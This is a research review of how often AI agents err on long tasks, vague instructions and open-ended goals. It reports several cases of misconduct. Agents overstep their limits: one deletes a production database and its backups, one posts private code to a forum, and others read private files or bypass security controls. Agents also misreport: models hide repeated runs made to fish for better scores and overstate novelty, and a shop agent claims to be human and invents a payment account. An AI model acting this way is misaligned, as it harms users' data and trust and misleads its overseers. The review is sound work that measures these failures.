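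Mittal's tasks are synthetic, and the nine models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are old. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by looking up each link to find the next. Seven models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. Given the models' age, the 16-link results don't show what current agents can do. The individual percentages also look noisy, since Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 7% of runs with four links and 33% with 16.

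In Mittal's long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Agents rarely recovered after a first mistake, which could mean that the mistake itself made later steps harder.

### Errors in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether length itself causes failures, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common words with a number for each. Each turn gives the model one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had added correctly to its own previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't count again. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning first, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were free of errors.

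To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the model's past answers to control what proportion were wrong. The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 if every earlier answer was correct, and got steadily worse as the proportion of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes.

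Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned first were as accurate at turn 100 with a history of entirely wrong answers as with a history of correct ones. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176. Current agents generally reason before they act, so this self-conditioning may matter less for them than for the models in the main experiment.

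Deleting old turns helped the models that didn't reason, whereas Mittal's shortened histories made performance worse. The tasks may explain the difference. A running sum needs only the latest total, so the deleted turns contained nothing useful.

Failed actions can also make an agent's later work worse. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent succeeded in 40% of runs with no failed actions, and in 7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Harder chores could produce both more failed actions and less success, so the researchers also paused runs partway and inserted failed actions that changed nothing in the simulated house. Three insertions lowered success by 8 to 9 points, but neutral text of the same length lowered it by nearly 6. Across all the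 insertions they tried, failed actions lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did.

The gap between clean and error-filled runs was 33 points, roughly ten times the added effect of the inserted failures. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the worst runs contained many more failures than the researchers inserted. But much of the gap probably exists because the error-filled runs involved harder chores, and a company that looked only at its agents' logs would overestimate how much one error causes the next.

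### Longer reasoning and random errors

Length may also change the kind of error an agent makes. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and several partners, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into bias and variance. A model has a bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, and high variance if its answer changes from run to run. In science questions and software repairs, variance made up a larger share of the total error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

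Harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer runs were about as accurate on average as the shorter ones, but their errors were still more random and therefore harder to predict.

The comparison does not show whether length caused the failures, because the model determined how long each run was. Early confusion may make a run both long and erratic. When the researchers instead set a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and errors became slightly less random for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning alone therefore seems unlikely to have made the answers erratic.

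Random errors are easier to remove than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging four leaves a quarter of the variance. The bias stayed the same.

### A million steps without an error

Repeating each step and comparing the answers can make very long tasks possible. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that write out the whole solution in one go start to fail beyond five or six discs, which take 31 and 63 moves. With this method, Meyerson and colleagues got gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that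 doesn't reason at length before answering, to produce every move of the 20-disc solution correctly.

Their system calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The reply gives the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt. No call includes the rest of the history, so the context doesn't grow and old mistakes can't accumulate in it. In trials, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added discs.

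An error rate of one in a thousand would still spoil about a thousand moves, so the system also takes votes. It asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each call is right with probability p, calls err independently, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

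The chance of getting all s moves right is this probability raised to the power s. The table shows the results for the 20-disc puzzle if each call is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Wrong moves after voting | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | almost 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so that lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The real model erred less than 1% of the time, and a lead of three votes was enough.

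This is affordable only if the steps are small. Two calls that each write out 1,000 moves will rarely agree on all of them, because a single wrong move makes the answers differ. By the researchers' cost formula, if calls are 99% accurate per move, assigning 1,000 moves to each call would make the whole job more than 10,000 times as expensive as assigning one.

Voting works less well if the model gets the same step wrong every time. Meyerson and colleagues found more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong than independent errors would produce. They reduced the number of these moves by discarding replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since about one in ten overlong replies was wrong. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

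The result shows that more steps need not mean more errors per step. Like Zhao's restarted chains, it suggests that much of the harm comes from what builds up in the prompt during a long task, and that a short, correct description of the current state can prevent that harm.

Few real tasks are this easy to divide. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. The model needs no record of the past beyond the position of the discs. Each step has one right answer in a fixed format, so the system can compare votes by exact match. The researchers could also check a sample of moves against the known solution to estimate p and choose k. An agent debugging a large program has to discover the steps as it goes, and two good repairs may look entirely different. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models divide tasks themselves, but their tests so far are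 preliminary and involve multiplying large numbers.

Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. If calls are right only 40% of the time and the rest all give the same wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by three lowers accuracy to 23%. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly with their running sums. Their votes all came from calls with the same conversation history, which may have led to the same mistakes. An unclear instruction could also produce shared mistakes. If most calls respond to "clear some space this week" by cancelling the same important meeting, voting will select that mistake.

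## Unclear instructions and actions beyond the user's authority

The effect of open-ended instructions is easier to test than the effect of task length, because a researcher can reword a request without changing the rest of the task. Long tasks tend to end with a wrong or unfinished result, while open-ended instructions often lead the agent to overreach, even when it does the work competently.

### Vague targets and vague intentions

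UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 software-maintenance tasks that Ji and colleagues released in July 2026, comes closest to a direct test. The tasks include deleting an old branch of a code repository, rolling back a trial release and silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. The tasks that destroy data, for example, are based on GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017. Each task is worded in 32 ways, and the correct action is the same in all of them.

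The wording of the request varies in three ways. The intended action has four levels, from explicit to vague. The target also has four levels, from an exact name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects. The request also places the job on either a contained test system or a shared production system, the live one that customers and colleagues depend on.

The agents worked in isolated containers with approval prompts switched off. After each run, a program identified what the agent had changed by comparing the files, logs and services with their earlier state. A safe success is a run in which the agent did only the intended action. The program counted any other action as overreach, which could be on the wrong object, too broad or both. The table gives the results as shares of the runs in which the agents acted. The rows can add up to more than 100% because some overreach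 falls into both categories.

| Wording | Safe success | Wrong object | Action too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact target | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Vaguest target | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Explicit intent | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Vaguest intent | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained system | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Shared production system | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Each row averages over the other two features, so the first row includes many requests with vague intent. This may explain why nearly a third of actions overreached even when the target was exact.

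The agents acted only a little less often as the target became vaguer, in 70.9% of runs with an exact target and 59.5% with the vaguest one. Across all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, overreach therefore rose from about 23% to 54%, and safe success fell from 48% to 5%.

Since only the wording changed, this is good evidence that an open instruction causes errors. But much of the fall in safe success comes from the test's design. If "the old one" fits several objects, even an excellent agent that goes ahead will sometimes pick the wrong one. The agents' avoidable mistake was to go ahead instead of stopping or asking. A more capable model may find a clue to the target in a date or an owner's name, but it can't identify the target when the clues fit several objects equally well.

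Ji and colleagues conclude that a vague target does more harm than a vague intent. This is plausible, because an agent that can identify exactly which object the user means can often work out what to do with it. But the evidence for this comparison is weaker than the evidence that a vague target does harm. The two scales of vagueness have no common unit, so the vaguest target may be more extreme than the vaguest intent. The wordings with vaguer intent also add hints that the job concerns a production system, so they change two things at once.

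The study's headline overreach rates, 55.8% to 67.8% across the five combinations of model and harness, are also based only on runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the rates were between 27% and 46%. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, all small or no longer current. The direction of the effect should be the same for newer models, because the instructions would leave out the same details, but the percentages may differ.

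Missing details can also lower accuracy. In *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025), some of the models tested on database questions did significantly better when the question came with clarifying information.

### Stakes and shared systems

Agents in UnderSpecBench were almost as likely to act when the request described a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it described a contained one (65.5%), and the quality of their actions was the same. A careful employee would think longer before changing a production system than a test system. The requests described only two kinds of system, and only the wording differed, so a stronger warning might have had more effect.

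A test with newer models had a similar result. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduced AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 short tasks in ten areas, from office work to health care. Each task comes with a list of actions the user did not authorise. The set includes 91 pairs in which the same unauthorised action does direct harm in one version and none in the other. For example, an agent might wrongly delete files that are valuable in one version and worthless in the other. Agents overreached in 17.9% of runs when harm was possible and in 20.8% when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash overreached clearly less often when its actions could do harm (17.9% of runs against 24.4%).

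If an agent is no more cautious when more is at stake, giving it wider authority raises the expected loss roughly in proportion to the damage each mistake can do.

In UnderSpecBench, how often the agent acted too broadly depended heavily on what it had to work on. In seven of the nine groups of tasks, the agent changed a contained object, such as a file, a branch or a build, and acted too broadly in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the group. In the other two, it worked through a shared control system, such as the rules that route traffic or trigger alerts, and acted too broadly in 60% and 77% of runs. To silence one alert, for example, an agent may have to edit the settings that govern all of them, and a rule that is slightly too general will silence others as well.

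This comparison is across different tasks, and those on shared systems may be harder or less familiar. The agents also acted more often on these tasks. In the infrastructure and monitoring group, which had the 77% figure, they acted in at least 90% of runs, compared with about 65% in the whole test. The gap therefore comes partly from acting more often and partly from acting worse. The exact figure deserves little weight because the paper lists seven tasks in this group in one place and three in another.

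In 2026, an unclear instruction combined with broad authority when an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental businesses rely on. According to Ji and colleagues, the agent was working on a staging environment, a copy of the system used for trials, but the instruction did not confine it to that copy. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent also destroyed backups, which *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as stored on the same volume as the data. Nobody was asked to confirm the command.

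Ji and colleagues treat this as a case of an underspecified instruction, but it is equally a case of excessive access. A clearer request might have kept the agent away from the production database, but so might a password that worked only on the staging copy. Backups stored elsewhere would have made the error much less harmful without changing the error rate. One incident isn't enough to determine which of these matters most in general.

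### Putting the limits in writing

If missing details cause overreach, stating the limits should reduce it. Qu and colleagues tested this in May 2026 by giving coding agents ordinary requests with no trick or malicious command. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup holding the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five when running on the model Sonnet 4.6. It would have passed a test of task completion, because the rubbish was gone.

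The researchers wrote each of 76 scenarios in two versions, one with a paragraph stating what the user had consented to and one without it. The files and scoring were identical. The table shows the share of runs in which each of three models overreached in Claude Code.

| Model | Limits stated | Limits not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

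Qu and colleagues saw this result as a threat to the benchmark they were building. An agent that receives a list of permitted actions can do well by checking each action against the list, without judging what the user would want. A test that states the limits therefore measures how well the agent reads them, and we can learn little from a low overreach score on such a test about how the agent handles everyday requests in which people state no limits.

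The same result is encouraging for users because it suggests that agents mostly obey limits they can read. But it helps only with limits the user thinks to write down. Someone who wants a folder tidied may have forgotten that it contains a password backup, in which case they would want the agent to notice it.

The size of the effect is doubtful. When the researchers reran the MiniMax scenarios without stated limits using a different random seed, overreach was 6.6% instead of 21.1%, not far above the 3.9% with limits. In their main benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also vary the request style, files and distractions, GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of runs without stated limits and 11.8% with explicit ones. The gap for MiniMax was 3.1 points, and chance could explain both gaps.

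Qu and colleagues say that the other variations dilute the effect. Random variation in other features would make an average effect harder to detect, but would not by itself make it smaller. A drop from 17 points to 3 suggests that stated limits make little difference in most of the 500 scenarios, or that the limits in those scenarios were stated less effectively. The researchers treat the 17-point figure as an upper bound that applies to a hand-picked set of sensitive cases. Written limits probably help, but a user shouldn't expect them to eliminate overreach.

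Even clear limits can get lost during a long task, as Summer Yue says happened to her instruction to wait for approval.

### Ability without restraint

In AuthorizationBench, agents that completed more tasks did not overreach less. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses. Each of the 24 combinations attempted all 286 tasks once, and the agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

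In one task, a user asks why a program won't compile and lets the agent consult an online forum. An agent published sensitive code from the project in a forum reply, under the user's account, and then reported the correct fix. The user had given it permission to consult the forum, but not to post there.

Across the 24 combinations, the correlation between completing tasks and overreaching was zero. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of their tasks, yet GLM 5.3 overreached in 24% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15%. Agents also overreached about as often in the runs they completed (19.1%) as in those they didn't (19.7%). A company that measured only completion would record a success rate of 92%, although agents finished the job within the user's authority in only 75% of runs.

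UnderSpecBench shows how a test that measures only task completion could favour the agent that most often exceeds its authority. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate of safe success, at 37% of all runs, and also the highest rate of overreach, at 46%. It acted in 83% of runs, compared with about 48% for the agents based on Haiku 4.5, and acting more often produced both more safe successes and more overreach.

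More reasoning did not reliably help either. In AuthorizationBench, the average overreach rate was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Both changes were statistically significant.

Reasoning had a much clearer benefit in Sinha and colleagues' running sums, where it stopped earlier mistakes from causing later ones. This difference makes sense because a sum contains everything needed to find the answer, so more thought can correct a slip. With a vague request, more thought can improve the system's guess at what the user wants, but it can also produce a better argument for going ahead.

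Extra effort can give an agent more opportunities to overreach. At high effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash often kept exploring when it should have finished. When asked to find a quarterly target in its workspace, it listed the computer's running processes, searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file. It reached the limit of 35 steps without completing the task.

Overreach was fairly consistent from one attempt to the next. Zhang and colleagues ran each of 30 tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness. If each run had an independent 19% chance of overreach, 47% of these sets of three would contain at least one case. Only 24% did, so an agent that overreached on a task once must have tended to do so again. Users can therefore find many of these tasks in a trial and withhold them from the agent.

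### The model and the harness

Studies differ on whether the model or the harness matters more. In Qu and colleagues' 500 scenarios, the harness made the larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, an open-source harness, 5.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, 10.4% in Google's Gemini CLI and 27.7% in Claude Code. Models within one harness differed by at most 15.9 percentage points. The researchers attribute the low rate in OpenHands to the way it stops to ask whether it should continue. This didn't seem to reduce task completion much, as OpenHands completed 75% of its tasks and the other three completed between 70% and 74%, though the figures for OpenHands leave out runs that timed out.

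A follow-up study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), confirmed the importance of the harness but reversed the ranking. *SNARE* tested four harnesses with five models each, for 10,000 runs in total. It attributed 56% of the explained variation in overreach to the harness, 21% to the model and 23% to particular pairings of the two. OpenHands was the worst harness, with an average overreach rate of 36%, while the others averaged between 11% and 16%. With Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands went from 1.1% in the first study to 42.8% in the second.

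A change in scoring may explain part of the reversal. The first study counted only actions that matched a list of specific violations. *SNARE* also counts a run if the agent added or deleted any file unasked, so a harness that leaves temporary files behind would do badly even if users wouldn't object to them. *SNARE* also used different scenarios, chosen in a way that makes overreach more likely.

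The other two studies found that the model mattered more than the harness. The table gives the lowest and highest average overreach rates in each study, with runs grouped first by harness and then by model. Each rate is a share of all runs, including those in which the agent did not act.

| Study | Harness averages | Model averages |
|---|---|---|
| *Overeager Coding Agents* | 2% to 17% | 7% to 11% |
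| *SNARE* | 11% to 36% | 10% to 26% |
| AuthorizationBench | 18% to 20% | 15% to 24% |
| UnderSpecBench | 30% to 30% | 28% to 46% |

The first row covers the three models that ran in all four harnesses. The last row compares two models in OpenCode, an open-source harness, with the same models in their makers' harnesses. It also compares three models within OpenCode.

The studies may disagree because two of them removed some of the differences between the harnesses. Ji and colleagues ran every harness in fully autonomous mode, and Zhang and colleagues gave their three harnesses the same task information and business tools. Qu and colleagues compared products that still differed in when they stopped for the user.

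An agent's overreach rate depends on both the model and the harness. In the *SNARE* study, GLM-5 overreached in 8% of runs in Claude Code and 57% in OpenHands. A company that changes the harness after testing an agent can't assume that the old rate still applies, even if the model, instructions and permissions stay the same.

### From test rates to everyday use

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one of them, but this rate applies only to tasks like theirs. They started from 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their authority, turned each into a task and wrote 242 variations. Every task therefore contains a known opportunity to overreach and an incentive to take it, such as a forbidden shortcut that takes fewer steps than the permitted route. Most everyday requests probably contain neither.

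In 87 pairs of tasks, agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures of this kind, compared with 17.6% when the material they read contained a malicious instruction. Developers have worked hard to make models resist malicious instructions, which may explain the difference. An awkward procedure, or an urgent item next to the one the user asked about, has no obvious warning signs.

Other features of AuthorizationBench lower its rate. It counts only the unauthorised actions on each task's list, so it misses any that the researchers did not foresee. Runs lasted about five minutes at most, so it also misses overreach that appears only late in a long job. Because of these omissions, the 19.2% figure cannot simply be scaled down to get an everyday rate.

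The overall rate in *SNARE* was 19.5%, but the similarity is a coincidence. During the test, its software identified which kinds of scenario most often led to overreach and ran those more often. It also added phrases or files that nudged the agent towards overreach. The researchers call the result an elicitation rate, meaning how often they could bring about the behaviour, and say that ordinary sampling would produce less of it.

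Whether an action went beyond the request is also sometimes debatable. In one *SNARE* scenario, the user asks an agent to move an old database to a new layout and reuse the existing configuration. Claude Code opened a configuration file that contained live credentials and copied the production database's connection details into a script. Copying them was careless, since the script could have referred to them by name. The study also counts opening the file as out of scope, but this was arguably part of the job because the user had asked the agent to reuse the configuration.

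Human reviewers also disagreed with some of the scoring in the earlier study. Qu and colleagues had people check 50 runs, and the reviewers accepted 19 of the 25 cases that the program had marked as overreach. The other six were all in one category, where an empty folder could trigger the program's rule. The reviewers found no overreach that the program had missed.

Mittal and colleagues sorted the failures described in the Reddit posts they studied into 23 categories to see which kinds occur outside tests. Some posts described several failures, and the total was 6,623. The table shows the categories closest to overreach and failures to follow an explicit instruction.

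| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a serious step without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a security control | 1.3% |
| Went beyond its assigned role | 0.8% |
| Gave other agents too much work or authority | 0.6% |

The last five rows add up to about 14% of reported failures. In a typical example of the fifth, a user wanted only advice on a text, but the agent began rewriting it. Users reported ignored instructions (the first row) more often than work outside the task, which is another reason not to rely on written limits.

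The order of the rows may not reflect how common each failure is. Mittal and colleagues showed the users in their survey descriptions of the failures, and the share who had encountered each one did not correlate with its number of Reddit reports. For example, bypassing a security control makes up only 1.3% of the reports, but 5 of the 17 users who considered that failure had experienced it. They also rated it the most severe of the 23 failures. Seventeen users are too few to give a precise figure, and their answers cover a whole period of use, so they don't measure the share of tasks that went wrong.

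Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of reported failures in which the agent departed from its instructions or plan fell from 31% to 21%, while the share in which it ran on without progress, wasted resources or stopped too early rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users have responded by giving them larger and more complex tasks. If so, falling error rates are one cause of wider scope, and comparing failures from year to year will understate how much agents have improved on any given task.

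## Open-ended business and research goals

In most of the tests so far, a program could score the agent because the researchers knew the right result in advance, such as which branch to delete or what number a chain of sums should produce. A goal like "run this shop at a profit" or "find out whether this method works" has no right result known in advance. The agent has to choose its own subgoals and decide when the work is finished.

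Suppose a manager asks a calendar assistant to make the team's meetings more useful. The assistant could cancel some, shorten them all or ask for agendas. If it shortens every meeting by ten minutes without causing a clash, each step is correct, but the meetings may still be no more useful because the team needed the time. A program can count clashes, but only someone who knows the team can judge whether the meetings improved.

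An agent with an open-ended goal can do good work on the wrong task, or stop before the work is good enough. The error rate per task is also harder to measure, because it depends on how strict the judge is.

### Code that passes its tests

Software tasks show how much measured success depends on how the work is judged, because the same code can be scored automatically and reviewed by people. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and found none good enough to merge into its project without changes.

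Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the contrast between 38% and zero is less certain than it looks. Even if half of all test-passing code were fit to merge, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time. The faults are more informative. All four submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. In one, the main function had an error that the developers' tests missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original jobs took.

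Most of these faults are unfinished work. A request to add a function rarely mentions documentation, because the developers of a mature project take it for granted. The agent had to work out what counted as finished, and it stopped too early.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 296 patches (proposed code changes) from five models. Four project maintainers reviewed the patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them, so their verdicts are noisy.

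METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for the noise, so a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests were not good enough to merge. The adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they wrongly accepted one bad patch in ten, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean 41% of the patches were good.

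Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a good solution that works differently. METR found little sign of this. When maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues.

Both of METR's studies judge the same work in different ways. They are good evidence that an automatic score can miss many errors, but they don't show that a wider goal causes more errors, because no agent received a narrower version of the same job. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas developers usually revise their code after a review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

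### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues came closer to measuring openness when they built METR's first time horizons. They listed 16 features that make real work messy and gave each of their longer tasks a point for every one it had. Some features concern the goal, such as instructions that don't explain how the work will be scored, while others don't, such as a mistake that the agent can't undo or a situation that changes while it works. The average task scored about 3, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

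After allowing for task length, success rates fell by about 8 percentage points for each extra point of messiness. Two tasks that take a person equally long but differ by four points of messiness would therefore differ by about 32 percentage points in success rate. Because the comparison is between different tasks, the messier ones may have been harder in other ways. A single messiness score also can't separate the effect of unclear goals from that of unforgiving surroundings.

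Agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, so messiness seems to have delayed success without limiting how far agents could improve. But agents still lag on work that depends on judgement. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The report is second-hand, and the result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same staff would find a colleague's design useful.

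### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a goal much messier than any of METR's original tasks. An agent was given the central question from each of two unpublished papers and wrote its own paper on it, which researchers who had written the originals then graded. Because the originals were unpublished, the agent couldn't look up their findings, and the graders had already spent months on the same question. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for.

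The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. For each question it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments and full access to the web. It was meant to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The persona paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing folder, an agent found and fixed the fault. The literature reviews impressed the graders, who said that the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

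The agents went wrong when they had to choose what to do next. On the persona question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the detector question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests. It had 110 hours left, but instead of looking for a seventh approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

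The agents were also poor at deciding when to stop. Kirgis and colleagues had them send each draft to a second AI agent that acted as a conference referee. In fifteen rounds of revision, the referee never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

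Some of the errors were unrelated to the open-ended goal. Both papers exceeded an explicit page limit, and the agents ignored rules on exploration time that they had acknowledged early in the run. These errors look more like agents losing track of instructions, as they do in other long tasks.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Conference reviewing is also erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a rerun would reject about half of the accepted ones. But the reviewers here were confident, and their scores of 1 and 2 were not borderline.

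A rerun of the detector question with a different model and harness (GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex) also produced no novel contribution. This time the agent used its whole model budget in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. No human team tried to answer either question in six days, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure was due to their difficulty.

### A research goal with an automatic score

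People may need to check the work even when the goal comes with a number to improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch compared the models' results with SDPO, a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

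GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated what they had done. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs with a useless method will on average make it look 1.5 points better than it is. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented existing ideas as largely new. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully.

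By contrast, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study dropped their more attractive claims when experiments failed to support them, and the researchers found no significant attempt to game the grading. This difference may be because the agent in Epoch's task could raise its score by luck, but the models were also different.

### A shop run by Claude

A business goal also has an automatic score, the bank balance. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from the testing firm Andon Labs. The model was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system.

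The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also gave discounts to Anthropic's staff, who made up nearly all of its customers. After someone pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

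The discount errors came from the agent's broad goal. An assistant whose only job was to keep customers happy could hand out discounts without making a mistake. The shopkeeping agent had to weigh pleasing customers against making a profit, and it repeatedly chose to please the customer. Other errors would have been mistakes in any job. The agent told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and at one point it claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer.

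For a second phase, which it described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It added a customer database, better web search and stock records that showed what each item had cost. It also required the agent to research prices and delivery times before giving a customer a quote. Anthropic added one agent to sell custom merchandise and another to act as chief executive. Loss-making weeks became rare during this phase.

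These changes overlapped, so it isn't clear which of them improved the results. Anthropic thought the checking procedure was among the most useful. It raised the quoted prices and lengthened the delivery times, but made both more realistic. The procedure narrowed the agent's scope in one respect, because the agent no longer decided whether to check before answering, but its overall goal stayed as broad as before.

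Dividing the roles had mixed results. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the shop gave away half as many items. But the chief executive was a poor check on the agent it supervised because it was also too generous. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive.

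The agents could also still consider unplanned proposals. They favored a deal to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. An agent limited to a fixed list of products and suppliers could not have made that mistake.

Neither phase gives an error rate. Monthly profit combines the results of hundreds of decisions, and some bad decisions make money by luck. Many of the customers were employees who enjoyed trying to trick the agent, so ordinary customers might have cost it less. Anthropic also had no human shopkeeper running the same shop for comparison.

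### Progress on the same projects

In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues test each agent on the same 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. A project counts as a success only if they judge the agent's work at least as good by the standard of a paying client.

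The first four figures in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the rest come from Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2.

| Agent | Share of projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
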